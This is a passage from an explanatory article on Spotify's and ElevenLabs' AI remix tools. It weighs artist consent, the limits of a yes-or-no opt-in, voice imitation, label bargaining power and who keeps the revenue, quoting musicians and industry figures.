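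Some musicians value the contact with fans that remixes bring, even without a hit. Cirisano said artists had told her they would rather engage with fans through remixes than promote themselves with videos of getting dressed. Music Business Worldwide reported that Amy Stroup, whose group is on ElevenLabs' second album, welcomed the chance to "invite others in on the process". These are a few favourable comments, and Stroup's comes from ElevenLabs' own launch publicity.

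### Control, consent and pressure

Kołodziej (2026) joked in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion* that Spotify had found music's biggest remaining problem, which was that people still sometimes hear a song as the artist intended. Spotify and the labels answer that artists can decline. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, adds that fans already make altered versions, and that without a system of rights artists lose control and income.

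Opting in gives artists only limited control, however, because they agree before hearing what fans will make. Cirisano imagined a vegan singer whose fan rewrites her lyrics to praise meat, and said some artists would accept certain changes to their words but not others. Artists can't specify which changes they accept through a single yes-or-no choice. ElevenLabs and Spotify could let artists allow tempo changes but forbid new lyrics, or approve each remix before others can hear it, though neither appears to have announced such settings.

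Imitating a singer's voice needs its own permission. One planned use of Spotify's tool is to make a song sound as if a different artist were covering it. The reported plan pays the artists behind the original, but it is unclear what the imitated singer would receive. Wares said on On Point that control over voice, image and likeness should go beyond the decision to opt in. That applies at least as much to ElevenLabs, which promises personalized vocals.

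Some artists will refuse. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, called using AI in her own music a "hard line" in October, although she wasn't asked about Spotify's tool. Under the plans for both Spotify and ElevenLabs, Universal's agreement would not commit her to taking part. This answers the objection that a label might consent in an artist's place, as long as the choice stays with the artist. But in future, a label could ask a new singer to agree in advance as part of her record contract, when she has little power to negotiate.

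Krukowski doubts that artists are free to refuse, even when the choice is formally theirs. He said that professionals can't afford to leave streaming, because it brings in 84% of recorded-music revenue in the United States, and that the largest companies negotiate its terms without musicians. Declining the remix tool is less drastic than leaving streaming, because an artist can keep her songs on Spotify, but it could still cost her money. In the earlier example, if remixes raised everyone else's streams by 10% and she stayed out, her share of the pool would fall from 1% to 0.91%. She would earn about 9% less unless the pool grew.

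The labels present the agreements as a source of income as well as protection. Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, said responsible AI could "unlock new revenue opportunities for the creative community". Angelo describes such licences as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. Krukowski counters that the companies may keep this money. He objects to platforms and labels profiting from something fans already do, under terms that musicians didn't help set. He doesn't mind fans altering his songs, and said unauthorized use doesn't threaten him. Wares, who prefers licensed remixes to unlicensed ones, agreed that independent artists need a say in the terms, for example through unions.
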